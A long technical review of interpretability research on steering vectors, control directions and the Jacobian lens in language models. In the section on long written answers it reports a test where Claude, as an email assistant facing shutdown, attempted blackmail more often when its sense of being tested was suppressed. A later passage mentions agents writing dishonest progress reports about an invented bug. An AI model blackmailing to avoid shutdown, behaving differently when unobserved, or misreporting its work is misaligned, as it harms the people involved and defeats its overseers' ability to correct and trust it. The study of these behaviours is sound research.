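Removing a direction at every layer stops later layers from restoring it. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) did this at all 80 layers of a model for a direction that produces what it calls derailed responses. Derailments fell from 21 to 9 out of 50 in one test and from 23 to 5 in another. Removing a random direction changed the wording of at least 42 of the 50 responses in each test but preserved the behaviour. The learned direction therefore accounts for most of the derailments in these tests, though some still occur without it.

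A necessity test also requires a model that already shows the behaviour. In *The Pain Axis* (2026), adding a direction made models express distress, but removing it had no visible effect in 24 of 25 models. The models weren't expressing distress before the removal, so we learn little from this about whether expressing distress depends on the direction. Srivastav's test avoids this problem because Qwen was already writing Chinese.

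### Swapping values between real prompts

Another test swaps coordinates between prompts that naturally produce different behaviour. *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (Shih, Winnicki and Cao, 2026) applies this test to prompts that contradict what a model has learned. One prompt states that the grass is definitely purple, and the other presents the same claim as an unverified rumour. Both then ask what colour the grass is. Qwen2.5-7B answers "purple" much more often after the first prompt.

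To find a direction for the claim's authority, the researchers used prompts with true claims, so that the prompt and the model's memory supported the same answer. They subtracted the average activation for rumours from the average for confident claims. Adding four times this difference to the model's activations on rumour prompts with false claims raised the share of answers that followed the prompt from 14% to 76%.

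At eight layers, the researchers gave each low-authority prompt the coordinate of its matched high-authority prompt, and vice versa. Together, the two swaps closed 68% of the behavioural gap in Qwen, 56% in Llama and 30% in OLMo. Swaps along random directions closed almost none of it.

These percentages add the effects of both swaps. Suppose a model follows confident claims 90% of the time and rumours 10% of the time, a gap of 80 points. If the direction accounted for the whole effect, one swap would raise 10% to 90% and the other would lower 90% to 10%, a total change of 160 points, or 200% of the gap. A figure of 68% therefore means that each swap produced about a third of the full change on average. The abstract describes the swaps as reproducing 30% to 68% of the shift, which makes the effect sound twice as large.

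The result is still better evidence of natural use than ordinary steering provides, because every inserted value came from a real prompt. But it leaves about two-thirds of the effect in Qwen unexplained.

### Extra coordinates and shuffled labels

Shih and colleagues tried to capture the rest by swapping up to four coordinates at each layer. The first was the authority direction. The others came from the main ways in which the differences between paired prompts varied. They fitted all the directions on 36 subjects, such as grass, and tested them on 24 new ones in Qwen2.5-7B. In these results, 1 means that a swap produces the full change:

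| Coordinates swapped per layer | Average effect of a swap |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.326 |
| 2 | 0.691 |
| 3 | 0.755 |
| 4 | 0.836 |

The directions worked on new subjects, so they can't just encode facts about grass. This seems to support the view that authority occupies several dimensions and that the researchers had found most of them.

The shuffled-label control tests whether that success depended on the authority labels. Shih and colleagues randomly assigned the same training activations to fake "high" and "low" classes, keeping the classes balanced within each colour. They formed new pairs and fitted directions using the same procedure. They used these directions to make swaps on the test subjects, still copying values between real high-authority and low-authority prompts. They repeated this process 99 times.

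The control used 99 sets of directions fitted to shuffled labels, with the same activations, fitting method, number of directions, layers and test prompts. With two coordinates, all 99 shuffled sets did at least as well as the real set. With four, 66 did. For the real set to stand out at the usual 5% level, no more than four could have done so. If the correct labels made the extra coordinates effective, the shuffled sets should have done worse, so these results don't support that explanation.

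Testing on new subjects couldn't reveal this problem, because the shuffled directions worked on new subjects too. A swap between real prompts carries over part of whatever differs between them, so any directions along which the prompts differ strongly may change the answer. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), which sets out standards for claims about how models explain themselves, uses a similar control to test whether the fitting procedure alone can produce an effect. In Qwen, the fitting procedure alone could produce the effect, so the effect's size is no evidence that the extra coordinates specifically represent authority.

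The extra directions may still have something to do with authority, despite the control. Before extracting them, the researchers subtracted the average difference between the paired prompts, which removes much of the authority signal when the labels are real. With shuffled labels, the average difference is close to zero, so the signal stays in the data and the procedure may find it again. This could explain why the shuffled sets did so well.

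The original authority direction has better support. In Qwen, swapping along it had an average effect of 0.35 in the main experiment, compared with at most 0.049 for control directions built from differences between real activations. The advantage was smaller in the other models, where the authority direction's effect was 2.9 times that of the strongest such control in Llama and 2.2 times in OLMo.

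The direction also transferred poorly between tasks. On questions about what objects are made of, a direction learned from colours closed 9% of the gap, while one learned from materials closed 57%. A direction transferred between facts about states and facts about countries distinguished high from low authority almost perfectly, but swapping along it at any one layer had almost no effect on the answers. Swaps at several layers might have worked better, since they were stronger than single-layer swaps on the colour task.

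### How much of a direction survives shuffling

The same difficulty affects shuffled controls for ordinary steering vectors. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) studied a direction meant to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users whatever they say. The direction was the average difference between paired examples. The control reversed each pair with probability one half before averaging, then rescaled the result.

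If every pair differed by the same vector, reversing some of them would change only the length or sign of the average, and rescaling would restore the original direction or its opposite. Real pairs vary more, but in Qwen3-14B the shuffled directions still often resembled the real one. Of 320 shuffled directions, 25.3% had a cosine of at least 0.5 with it, while no ordinary random direction came close to that. Only four shuffled directions had a greater effect than the real one, and all four had cosines above 0.8 with it.

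The real direction narrowly failed this control at the preregistered 1% level (p = 0.016). The strongest controls were close copies of it, so the failure is weak evidence that the direction lacks the intended content. Luo and colleagues recommend publishing the cosines along with the p-value, which requires no further runs of the model.

They also compared the directions at strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on neutral text by the same amount. On average, ordinary random directions had 26.5% of the real direction's effect, and directions with a cosine of about 0.3 to the real one had 73%. Showing that a direction has more effect than random ones is therefore far from enough to show that this particular direction is responsible for a behaviour.

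### One vector for flattery and facts

A direction can pass a random control and still affect more than its label suggests. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, Buchan (2026) tested this by asking Llama-3-8B-Instruct to agree with both sides of the same question. In a casual conversation, the model agreed every time that cats are better pets than dogs, and 95% of the time that dogs are better than cats. It usually agreed that books are better than films but rejected the opposite claim, which looks more like a stable preference than sycophancy.

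Buchan subtracted the average activation before agreement from the average before disagreement and added the result at layer 8. Agreement on sycophantic topics fell by 89%, from a starting rate of 93%. Agreement with true statements, such as that the Earth is round, fell by 14%, from 96%. It fell by 20% in a broader average that apparently included a fact about dinosaurs, which the model accepted only 55% of the time before steering. Testing only false statements would not have revealed this side effect, because the model already rejected nearly all of them.

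The vector seems to carry a general tendency to disagree, much like the broad question-style direction that Zavattari and colleagues found in Gemma.

Buchan argues that the model represents sycophantic and factual agreement differently. The subspaces spanned by the ten main directions of variation for each kind had a similarity of 0.153, where 1 means identical, compared with an average of 0.317 for random splits of the same activations. But the steering vector lay almost equally in both subspaces, with 31% of its squared length in one and 33% in the other. Buchan concludes that the distinction is readable but that this vector can't be used to target one kind of agreement alone.

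The evidence for separate subspaces is weaker than it looks, because the two sets of prompts differ in topic as well as in the kind of agreement, with cats and coffee in one set and vaccines and the Moon landing in the other. Random splits mix the topics, so they don't control for this. The activations also come from the end of the prompt, before the model writes anything, so they should be nearly identical each time the same prompt is repeated. The 54 factual activations therefore represent only six different prompts, too few to define ten meaningful directions. Splitting the sycophantic topics into two groups would show how much separation comes from topic alone.

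It is also unclear why steering reduced agreement less for factual statements. Buchan suspects that the difference arises as the model writes its answer. A simpler possibility is that the model was more confident about the facts than the agreement rates show. If steering lowered the log-odds of "yes" by 5 on every question, agreement of 93% would fall to 8%, but agreement of 99.9% would fall only to 87%. Twenty trials per statement are too few to distinguish 99.9% from 99%. Measuring the log-odds directly would show how much of the difference this explains.

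The drop in factual agreement also depended on the prompt. At half the steering strength, agreement with three true statements fell from 100% to 97% in the casual conversation, but from 100% to 70% when the prompt neutrally asked whether the model agreed. There was almost no sycophancy to remove under the neutral prompt, where agreement on the sycophantic topics was only 5% before steering.

Luo and colleagues ran a similar check on two models, with users who stated either the right or the wrong answer to a factual question. They scored the models' answers in two ways. In all four combinations of model and score, steering favoured the correct answer when the user was wrong. In three of the four, it also made the correct answer less likely when the user was right. That pattern looks more like opposing the user than correcting facts. In written answers that people rated, however, steering made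 DeepSeek-V2-Lite correct mistaken users more often without measurably worsening its answers when the user was right.

### Steering within a capability budget

An edit may also damage abilities unrelated to the target behaviour. Srivastav measured this on 200 easy science questions, which Qwen 3.5-2B answered with 92% accuracy before steering. Moderate steering made the model reason in Chinese 98% of the time and lowered accuracy to 80.5%, mainly because some replies no longer contained a valid answer. Strong steering produced Chinese every time but no valid answers, so a test that measured only language would rate it above moderate steering.

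When choosing a steering strength, Raj limited such losses on three multiple-choice benchmarks: MMLU (academic subjects), ARC-Challenge (science) and HellaSwag (common sense). Raj allowed a strength only if, on every benchmark, the lower end of the 95% interval for the estimated change in accuracy stayed within a loss of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. If no allowed strength helped, Raj left the model unsteered.

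On new questions, a steering claim survived if the behaviour still clearly moved the right way and all three benchmarks stayed within the same limit. A failure could not lead to a new choice of layer or strength. The four models, seven behaviours and two steering directions gave 56 possible claims for each limit:

| Loss allowed | Claims with any steering | Claims that survived |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 |
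| 3 points | 55 | 40 |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 |

Under the strictest limit, the behavioural effect held up in 23 of the 24 cases, so nearly all the failures came from the benchmarks. But an edit can fail a benchmark without making the model worse. With 1,500 questions, an edit that corrected as many answers as it spoiled would still fail the one-point limit if it changed more than about 4% of the answers, because the interval would be too wide. Raj acknowledges that the low survival rate may partly reflect this uncertainty.

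### Three control directions at the same settings

At each of the 109 distinct steering settings, Raj compared the real direction with 20 random directions of the same length, 20 shuffled directions made by Luo and colleagues' method, and 20 random directions matched on disturbance. Raj matched the last group by adjusting the strength until the edit changed the model's next-token predictions on 48 unrelated prompts about as much as the real direction did.

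The learned directions raised the probability of the intended answer by 12.4 percentage points on average, while all three controls averaged close to zero. This is strong evidence that the effects depend on the directions themselves and not just on the size of the disturbance.

But the averages make the shuffled control look weaker than it is. A shuffled direction may point partly towards the real one or partly away from it, and these effects cancel over many draws. Raj also found that, across the four models, the real direction beat the 97.5th percentile of its controls at 96% of settings for random directions of equal length, 84% for random directions matched on disturbance, and 72.5% for shuffled directions. We would expect the lower figure for shuffled directions if some of them keep much of the real direction, as Luo and colleagues found.

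### Losses outside the protected benchmarks

Performance fell outside the three protected benchmarks. With the three-point limit on those benchmarks, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by an average of 10.2 points. The test used only 64 problems, and the fall was clear in just 14 of 56 conditions, but the average loss is much larger than the limit. Perplexity on Wikipedia text, which measures how badly a model predicts each next token, rose by 6.6%. The protected benchmarks all ask the model to choose between given options, whereas GSM8K requires it to write out a solution, where one early mistake can spoil the rest.

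The behavioural effects were also less reliable in free writing. Raj had another language model score the answers from 0 to 4, with no indication of which came from a steered model. For sycophancy, the average score was 1.35 with downward steering, 2.29 without steering and 2.77 with upward steering. For hallucination, meaning made-up information, steering in either direction raised the average score from 1.86 to about 2.08. An edit that reduced hallucination on multiple-choice questions could therefore increase it in written answers.

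Even with a limit of 4,096 tokens, Llama 3.1 failed to finish 7 of 24 answers when Raj steered it away from refusing, and 5 of 24 when Raj steered it towards hallucination. A coherence check on one-word answers, like the one Tiwari and colleagues used for their truth probe, can't detect this failure. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) proposes a broader set of 15 measures, including language quality, general abilities, and safety and reliability. It compares the steered and unsteered models on the same prompts at every strength tested, so a researcher can see what gets worse with each increase in the target behaviour.

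## Swapping one word's direction for another inside Claude

Nearly all the edits described so far began with a label, such as "sycophantic" or "true", and examples that someone had sorted by it. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, found directions without sorted examples. They gave each word in a model's vocabulary its own direction, based on how a push along that direction changes what the model is likely to say. They then swapped one word's direction for another's and checked whether the answers to several different questions changed to match. In Claude, the swaps worked very well for countries and not at all for small numbers. Results on open models are mixed.

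### A direction from an average effect

The method is called the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a matrix of slopes, like the one Shafran and Geva used to estimate how a small push changes the logits in a single context. Gurnee and colleagues instead measured the slopes from an activation at layer ℓ to the final residual stream, at the same token and every later one, and averaged them over 1,000 passages of ordinary text:

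J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, over all t′ ≥ t

The model's output matrix has one row, u_w, for each token w in the vocabulary. Apart from a normalisation step, the dot product of that row with the final activation is the token's logit. Combining the row with the average slopes gives the token's direction at layer ℓ:

v_w = J_ℓᵀ u_w

The dot product v_w·h scores how strongly an activation h disposes the model to output w, now or later. Ranking every token by this score gives a readable list of words.

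Averaging removes effects that depend on the context. Suppose an activation has two numbers. Raising the first by 1 always raises the logit of "spider" by 1. Raising the second by 1 raises that logit by 3 in half of contexts and lowers it by 3 in the other half. The average slopes are 1 and 0, so the direction for "spider" is (1, 0), although the second number has the larger effect in every context.

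A trained probe gets its direction from labelled examples. The Jacobian lens uses the word as the label and derives the direction from a causal effect. In the earlier two-number model, the lens would therefore give no weight to the first number, even though a probe could read it perfectly. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) explains that v_w is the direction that raises w's score most steeply on average across contexts. This holds only for very small pushes, and Shafran and Geva found that the directions with the most influence on the output vary a lot between contexts.

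The logit lens, which Billa used to predict where steering works, is the Jacobian lens without the slopes. It reads the middle layers as if they already used the final layer's coordinates. The tuned lens, a related method, fits a linear map that predicts the model's final output from each layer. On a question whose answer was the colour of Mars, the tuned lens showed "red" from about 38% of the way through the model, while the Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red".

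Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, suggests a reason for this in his part of *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a set of responses that Anthropic invited. A fitted map learns to predict what the later layers usually compute from an activation. A slope measures the effect of a change too small to set off that further computation, so it stays closer to what the activation contains now.

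### From spider to ant

Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". The word "spider" is in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the lens shows it in the middle layers. To test whether the model uses it, Gurnee and colleagues wrote the activation as

h = a·v_spider + b·v_ant + rest

where the rest is perpendicular to both word vectors. They then exchanged a and b, which amounts to the edit

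h → h + (a − b)(v_ant − v_spider)

If an activation contained 5 units of the spider vector and 1 of the ant vector, the swap would change it to 1 unit of spider and 5 of ant. Making this swap at every token changed the answer to "6".

They repeated the test on 50 questions that involved an intermediate step that the model did not state, choosing each replacement word at random from the same category as the original. A swap counted as a success only if the answer that fitted the new word became the model's top prediction. Swaps succeeded in 54% of cases for Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three models tested, and in 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. This standard is stricter than the one in the truth-probe and ask-or-act studies, where the model had only two possible answers, so any edit that moved the model off one answer produced the other.

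The edit might still push the model straight to the answer if the ant vector contains a little of the vector for "6". In that case, swapping "spider" for "ant" should start to work at the same depth as swapping "8" for "6". In Sonnet, swapping the middle step took effect about 17% earlier than swapping the answer, which suggests that the model used the inserted word to work out the new answer.

An arithmetic example makes the shortcut look even less likely, though it is only one hand-picked calculation. Sonnet correctly answers "(4 + 17) * 2 + 7 =" with 49, and the lens shows 21, 42 and 49 in turn. Replacing 42 with 63 made the model answer 70, which is 63 + 7. Replacing 21 with 63 made it answer 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. Both swaps inserted 63, so a direct push towards one answer can't explain both results. Swapping the vectors for 4 or 17 had almost no effect, so the first addition probably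 doesn't use these directions.

### From France to China

The researchers also replaced the direction for "France" with the one for "China" on prompts that each asked for a different fact. The model gave Beijing as the capital, Chinese as the language and Asia as the continent. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a shorter account of the work, adds that the currency became the yuan.

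Several correct changes are better evidence than one. If the edit had only changed "Paris" to "Beijing", it might just have made the word "Beijing" more likely. But "Beijing" is the wrong answer to the other questions, so to get them all right, the later layers must combine the inserted content with each question. The researchers also used the same edit every time, so they could not tune it to each answer.

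Nanda points out that several correct answers could have another explanation. The vectors for "France" and "Paris" may share a general component for Frenchness, with a separate component for "capital city" added to make "Paris". Swapping Frenchness for its Chinese equivalent would then change all four answers, even if the model never used the country as a step in its reasoning. In Claude, the two kinds of swap worked at different depths, which counts against this explanation. If it were right, swapping the capitals should work about as early as swapping the countries.

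The full test covered countries, months, animals and number words, with four questions about each category and 12 ordered pairs of words per question. Of the 192 swaps, 76 produced the right new answer, and doubling the size of the edit raised this to 101. Without doubling, 42 of 48 swaps succeeded for countries, 34 of 96 for months and animals combined, and none of 48 for number words.

Countries had only six failures, so all four answers must have changed correctly for between 6 and 10 of the 12 pairs. This is very strong evidence that a single edit can work across questions for countries. In the other categories, this seems to happen only rarely.

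Gurnee and colleagues found that swaps failed mostly where the original word was only weakly present in the activation. They suggest that the model may handle small numbers outside these directions, or represent them in a way that single number words don't match. The swap formula explains some of the failures more simply. When a and b are nearly equal, the edit is close to zero, so doubling it barely helps. Adding a fixed amount of the new word's vector instead would test numbers more fairly.

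### Readable in every task, used in some

Another experiment distinguishes reading a word from using it. The researchers gave Sonnet eight passages, each in a recognisable language, and swapped the direction for that language's name with the direction for another's at the tokens of the question. When they swapped "Spanish" for "French" on a Spanish passage, the model said the language was French. Asked for a famous author in that language, it gave Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez.

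When the task was to continue the passage, however, the model kept writing fluent Spanish. It also still detected an inserted French sentence. The lens showed the language's name about equally often in all these tasks, but the edit affected only some of them.

Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the model uses these directions for reporting and flexible reasoning, but not for practised skills such as continuing a text. The result is consistent with that conclusion, but the edit did not change the passage, so a model continuing a Spanish text can still pick up the language directly from its tokens.

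A similar split appeared with line lengths. When the model was asked how many characters a line had, it answered "46", and a swap changed the answer to "65". When it only had to break lines at the right width, the swap had no effect. But the lens showed no number words during that task, so there was almost nothing to swap. The null result supports the claim that the count is stored elsewhere, but it isn't a separate test of whether the number directions matter.

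### The small part of a probe that does the work

The lens can also help explain why much of an ordinary probe's direction has no effect. The researchers took 90 questions with an unspoken middle step, such as "China", and built a difference-of-means direction for each step. They split each direction into the best-fitting combination of 25 word vectors and a remainder. The combination typically accounted for only 10% to 15% of the direction's squared length.

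| What the researchers swapped | Answers that changed as intended |
|---|---|
| The single word's lens vector | 60% |
| The word part of the probe | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the word coordinates held at their original values | 6% |

The last row is the most informative. Swapping the remainder sometimes worked, but mostly because later layers rebuilt the word part from it. When the researchers prevented this, little of the effect remained. Tiwari and colleagues also found that much of their truth probe's effect came from a few features, but they didn't test whether the other features worked through those few.

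A matching test on naming a chosen item used edits of equal size. Swapping the word part put the new item among the model's top five predictions in 59% of trials, while swapping the remainder did so in 5%. The word part would be expected to have some advantage, because the lens selects directions for their effect on later words and most other directions have little effect on anything. Comparing it with other influential directions that match no particular word would show how much the match to a word matters.

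### What the model loses without these directions

The vocabulary has more tokens than an activation has numbers, so the word vectors can span the whole space, and removing all their directions from an activation would leave nothing. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the "J-space" as the set of activations formed by adding positive multiples of a few word vectors, usually no more than 25. The J-space part of the activations accounts for at most 10% of their variation at any layer.

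To test which abilities depend on these word vectors, the researchers removed the ten most active ones at each token, over a range of layers. They kept the vector for any word among the model's ten most likely next tokens, so that the edit wouldn't simply delete the answer the model was about to give. When they edited the widest range of layers, accuracy on questions that require an intermediate step fell to almost zero. Scores for translation, summarising, analogies, sonnets and the trivia test TriviaQA fell well below those of the unedited Haiku 4.5.

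Performance hardly fell on other tasks, including the multiple-choice test MMLU, sentiment classification, judging whether a sentence is grammatical, and finding an answer in a given passage. On school mathematics problems, it fell much less when the model wrote out its working than when it answered directly. That makes sense if the written steps replace ones the model would otherwise have to keep in its activations.

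The researchers see this as a division between flexible reasoning and automatic processing, but the answer format could also explain it. In most of the tasks where performance held up, the prompt supplies the answer or a short list of possible ones, whereas most of the tasks where it fell require the model to come up with its own words. MMLU and TriviaQA both test factual knowledge, yet only TriviaQA scores fell sharply. Raj's steering also damaged written solutions more than multiple-choice answers. Asking the same questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form would show whether the edit damages reasoning or the production of words.

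Gurnee and colleagues also suggest that independence from the J-space could serve as a working definition of "automatic". This would make their main conclusion true by definition. They acknowledge that they can't yet predict which tasks will need these directions.

### Are these edits bound to steer words?

The lens selects directions for their effect on the model's words, so we would expect editing them to change what the model says. When Sonnet silently chose soccer and the researchers swapped in the direction for "Rugby", it reported rugby, but simply pushing the model towards saying "Rugby" would have produced the same answer.

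The evidence is stronger when the inserted word is not itself the answer. Besides the spider and arithmetic examples, the researchers edited a rhyme. Sonnet was about to end a line with "the coming fight", and the lens already showed "fight" at the start of that line. Swapping it for "light" at every token made the model write "the morning light", so the edit also changed the word before the rhyme. In another prompt, replacing the English "big" with "long" changed a Chinese answer from the character for "big" to the one for "long". This is weaker evidence, because English and Chinese words with the same meaning may have similar vectors.

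The objection is more serious for long written answers. In one test, Sonnet acted as an email assistant that learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the assistant down. Early in the prompt, the lens showed "fake" and "fictional". After the researchers removed the directions for 28 such tokens, the model wrote that the scenario was a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, up from 0.

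Nanda's "boring hypothesis" is that the edit just stopped the model from writing words like "test", and that the model behaves differently when it hasn't written that it is being tested. He still expects some real effect, because the unedited model never attempted blackmail, even in the roughly 52 runs where it didn't mention a test. If the true rate of blackmail in those runs had been 13 in 180, the chance of seeing none would be about 2%, assuming independent runs. This supports his view that some of the effect is real, although the runs without a mention may have differed in other ways. Removing 28 unrelated word directions would have been a useful control.

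Researchers trained Haiku 4.5 to answer requests to stop and reflect, using replies grounded in Anthropic's written principles, then tested it without asking it to reflect. On 27 transcripts in which an agent had invented a software bug, the average dishonesty score of its progress reports fell from 0.25 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Directions for words such as "ethical" and "honestly" were more active after training. Removing 176 of these directions raised the trained model's score to 0.22 and left the original checkpoint's at 0.25.

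This goes further than most comparisons of checkpoints, because an edit reversed most of the change in behaviour and had no effect on the earlier checkpoint. On a second test, which used role-plays with deceptive instructions, removing such directions raised the trained model's score by 0.18 but also raised the original's by 0.10, so much of the effect was not specific to the training. The researchers also chose the words using the test prompts. A model that can't easily produce words like "honestly" or "truth" may also be less able to write a confession, regardless of the edit's other effects.

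### Concepts with no word of their own

The lens has a direction for each token, so it misses concepts that span several tokens. "Blackmail" shows up only as "black", and the reader has to guess the rest. Nanda adds that many models split a number like 22 into separate digits, although they probably represent it as a single quantity.

Gurnee and colleagues tried to fill this gap with a "template lens". For each of about 12,700 words, they had Claude write passages that stop just before the word. They averaged the activations at the end of those passages to get μ_w, and computed

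t_w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ_w − μ)

where μ is the average over all the words, Σ describes how the activations vary together, and λ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. Swapping the template for "Tchaikovsky" with the one for "Beethoven" changed the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German. Over 112 pairs, the original lens did much worse on words of several tokens than on single-token words, while the template lens did about equally well on both.

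The formula is essentially the noise-corrected classifier that did so badly in Arora and colleagues' steering tests. Its success here has a mathematical motivation. Let g(h) be the probability that the model says w when its activation is h. If the activations follow a normal distribution, a result called Stein's lemma gives

average slope of g = Σ⁻¹ × average of g(h)(h − μ)

The left side is a causal quantity, close to what the Jacobian lens measures. The right side needs only recorded activations and the model's behaviour, and it points in roughly the direction the classifier finds. So under these conditions, a classifier trained to predict the model's upcoming output can recover a direction that causes that output. This isn't guaranteed for a probe trained on a property of the input, such as whether a statement is true. The match is only approximate, because real activations aren't normally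 distributed and the probability also depends on earlier tokens. Like the tuned lens, the template lens also sometimes shows the final answer too early.

### What the word "workspace" adds

The paper's title refers to global workspace theory, a proposal in neuroscience that information becomes available for report and reasoning when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised processes. Gurnee and colleagues offer structural evidence for a similar arrangement in Claude. In the middle layers, for example, the next feed-forward block amplifies word vectors up to about ten times as much as random directions. But the lens selects directions for their effect on the output, so it was likely to pick ones that later layers amplify.

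In their commentary, Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, see close parallels but also list differences, such as the lack of the feedback loops that sustain activity in the brain. In the same collection, Patrick Butlin and three co-authors note that the theory assumes separate modules for the workspace to connect, and that the paper doesn't show Claude has any. Nanda accepts the narrower claim that the model stores intermediate results in a shared format, which is the claim the swaps support, but declines to judge the comparison with the brain. The commentators also debate what the findings imply about consciousness. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on subjective experience.

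### Repeating the swaps on open models

With two junior researchers, Nanda built a lens for the open model Qwen 3.6 27B from only 25 short passages. He reports that the core claims replicated, but individual results varied. Swaps had only a weak effect on the model's answers about what it was thinking of. Reading and editing the middle step both worked well in tests involving several languages.

For questions with an unspoken middle step, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the middle step. Nanda suspects that his questions were too easy and involved pairs like France and Paris, whose vectors may be related in the way he describes. The rhyming and arithmetic tests failed, which he thinks could be due to experimental error or a weaker model. Both explanations are plausible, but in Claude those two kinds of test gave some of the best evidence against a simple push towards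 words, and that evidence has not yet been reproduced in Qwen.

One new finding from the group was that the lens often showed Chinese tokens meaning "what does this mean" on ambiguous sentences. Steering against these tokens made Qwen less likely to recognise a pun or continue a rhyme, while ablating them had little effect. The researchers tested this on six prompts, which they chose because the tokens were prominent in them.

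A smaller model gave clearer results on a simpler task. *MicroLens* (2026) edits one token's activation at one layer of Gemma 3 4B. At the best layer, swapping one country's lens direction for another's changed the model's answer to the new country's capital in 73% of cases. Swapping products changed the answer to the new product's company in 45%. Random edits of matched size succeeded at most 1% of the time. Copying the entire activation from a prompt about the new country or product succeeded in 99% and 95% of cases, respectively, so the swap transfers much of the relevant information but not all of it. Choosing the layer on half of the examples and testing on the other half changed the rates by at most five percentage points.

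### When the structure forms

Anthropic's researchers found readable word directions in the base model behind one of their assistants, so post-training can't be the only source of these directions. Post-training did change what activates them, though. When a user mentioned having taken 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, the assistant's activations showed "unsafe" and "dangerous" while it was still reading the message. At the same point, the base model's activations showed "pain" and "feels".

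Gurnee and colleagues call the structure "load-bearing" in the base model, meaning that the model's behaviour depends on it. But they compare the two checkpoints using readouts, not swaps, so the comparisons show what a person can read in the base model without establishing that the model uses it. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) applies a lens fitted on the base version of Olmo 3 7B to three later checkpoints and explicitly treats the resulting words as descriptions, not as evidence of causal use. Reusing a lens also assumes that post-training has left the average slopes much the same, although it changes the weights that determine them.

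We don't yet know how early in pretraining the structure appears, and Nanda's replication couldn't show this because it used a single finished model. Xun's results on Pythia are a reason not to rely on readouts to find out, since probes succeeded almost from the start while steering hardly ever worked. A better test would fit a new lens at each of Pythia's saved checkpoints and repeat the country swaps to find when one edit first changes several answers correctly.

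## Coordinates that people can describe, from neurons to purpose-built models

The Jacobian lens labels a direction with single words. More often, a person or a language model reads texts that strongly activate a coordinate and describes it with a short phrase, such as "measurements and distances". Researchers then test how well the phrase predicts when the coordinate is active on new texts. This test doesn't measure how the coordinate affects the model's answer.

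### Scoring a description

In *Mixture of Wide Experts*, Mankash, Prasad and colleagues (2026) ran 1,024 new passages through a model and recorded which token in each passage activated each coordinate most strongly. For each coordinate, a language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, read the 20 passages with the strongest activations and wrote a description of the coordinate. It then rated how well the description fitted the next 20 passages, from 0 to 10. The raw score, r, is the average rating divided by ten.

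A vague description can do well on this test. "Technical writing" would fit most passages in a collection of science and code, whichever coordinate it was written for. The researchers therefore also rated the same passages against a description of a different coordinate from the same layer, which gives a score q, and computed

specificity = (r − q) / (1 − q)

If the right description scores 0.60 and the borrowed one 0.20, specificity is 0.50. Specificity is zero when the right description does no better than the borrowed one. The 40 passages are the top 4% of the 1,024, so the score doesn't cover weaker activations.

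Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire, an interpretability company, used three other tests in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They had AI agents describe neurons in the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In one test, a judge model saw only a neuron's description and had to distinguish random text from passages that made the neuron fire, which it did with 95% accuracy. This test isn't very demanding. For a neuron that responds to Colorado, the description "American places" might do nearly as well as "Colorado", because most random text isn't about American places.

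In the second, harder test, the judge predicted the neuron's strength token by token from the description, and the researchers used these predictions in place of the real values. This repaired 73% of the repairable damage caused by switching the neuron off. A wrong prediction does more damage where the model depends on the neuron, so the test gives most weight to the activations there. In the third test, a model used the description to write new text, which made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

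Even the second test doesn't require the description to mention the neuron's effect. The model's own weights still turn each predicted strength into a change in the output, so a description that covers only when the neuron fires can score well even if nobody knows what that change is.

### What a neuron adds

A neuron is one unit inside a feed-forward block. It computes a single number a from the incoming activation and adds a multiple of one fixed vector w to the residual stream:

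h → h + a·w

This leaves two things to describe: what makes *a* large and what *w* does to the output. Most earlier work described the first. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) concentrates on the second and uses the Jacobian lens to read *w*.

Their first example is neuron 2,760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It adds "John" when the prompt calls for either the password-cracking tool John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs seem unrelated, but the neuron's output is the same for both. An automated description of when the neuron fires doesn't mention John. The neuron's effective activations are negative, so it adds −w, where w is its output weight vector, and someone who read w itself would get the neuron's effect backwards.

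Some of this consistency is built in because w is fixed. A neuron can't add "John" on one occasion and "Paris" on another unless w contains both or the sign changes. We therefore need to know how often w combines unrelated concepts. Shone and Dunlap estimate that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. The true figure could be higher, because the lens can miss a concept that has no word of its own.

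They tested their hypotheses with two kinds of edit, switching neurons off and moving their outputs to other layers. If a vector's meaning changed with depth, moving a neuron's output should change its effect. They found that the output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, so one description can serve for more than one depth.

Facts were spread over many neurons, so making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many of them. These neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. A neuron's description can therefore be correct, and the neuron can contribute to the answer, even when the answer doesn't depend on that neuron alone.

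In a companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), the same two researchers used the descriptions to choose neurons by what makes them fire and what they add, without training on labelled examples. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than trained classifiers. They steered models about as well as trained methods did. The researchers also compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in its base model, and concluded that fine-tuning reuses functions the neurons already had from pretraining. This agrees with the evidence that fine-tuning on bad advice makes an existing persona more active instead of creating a new one.

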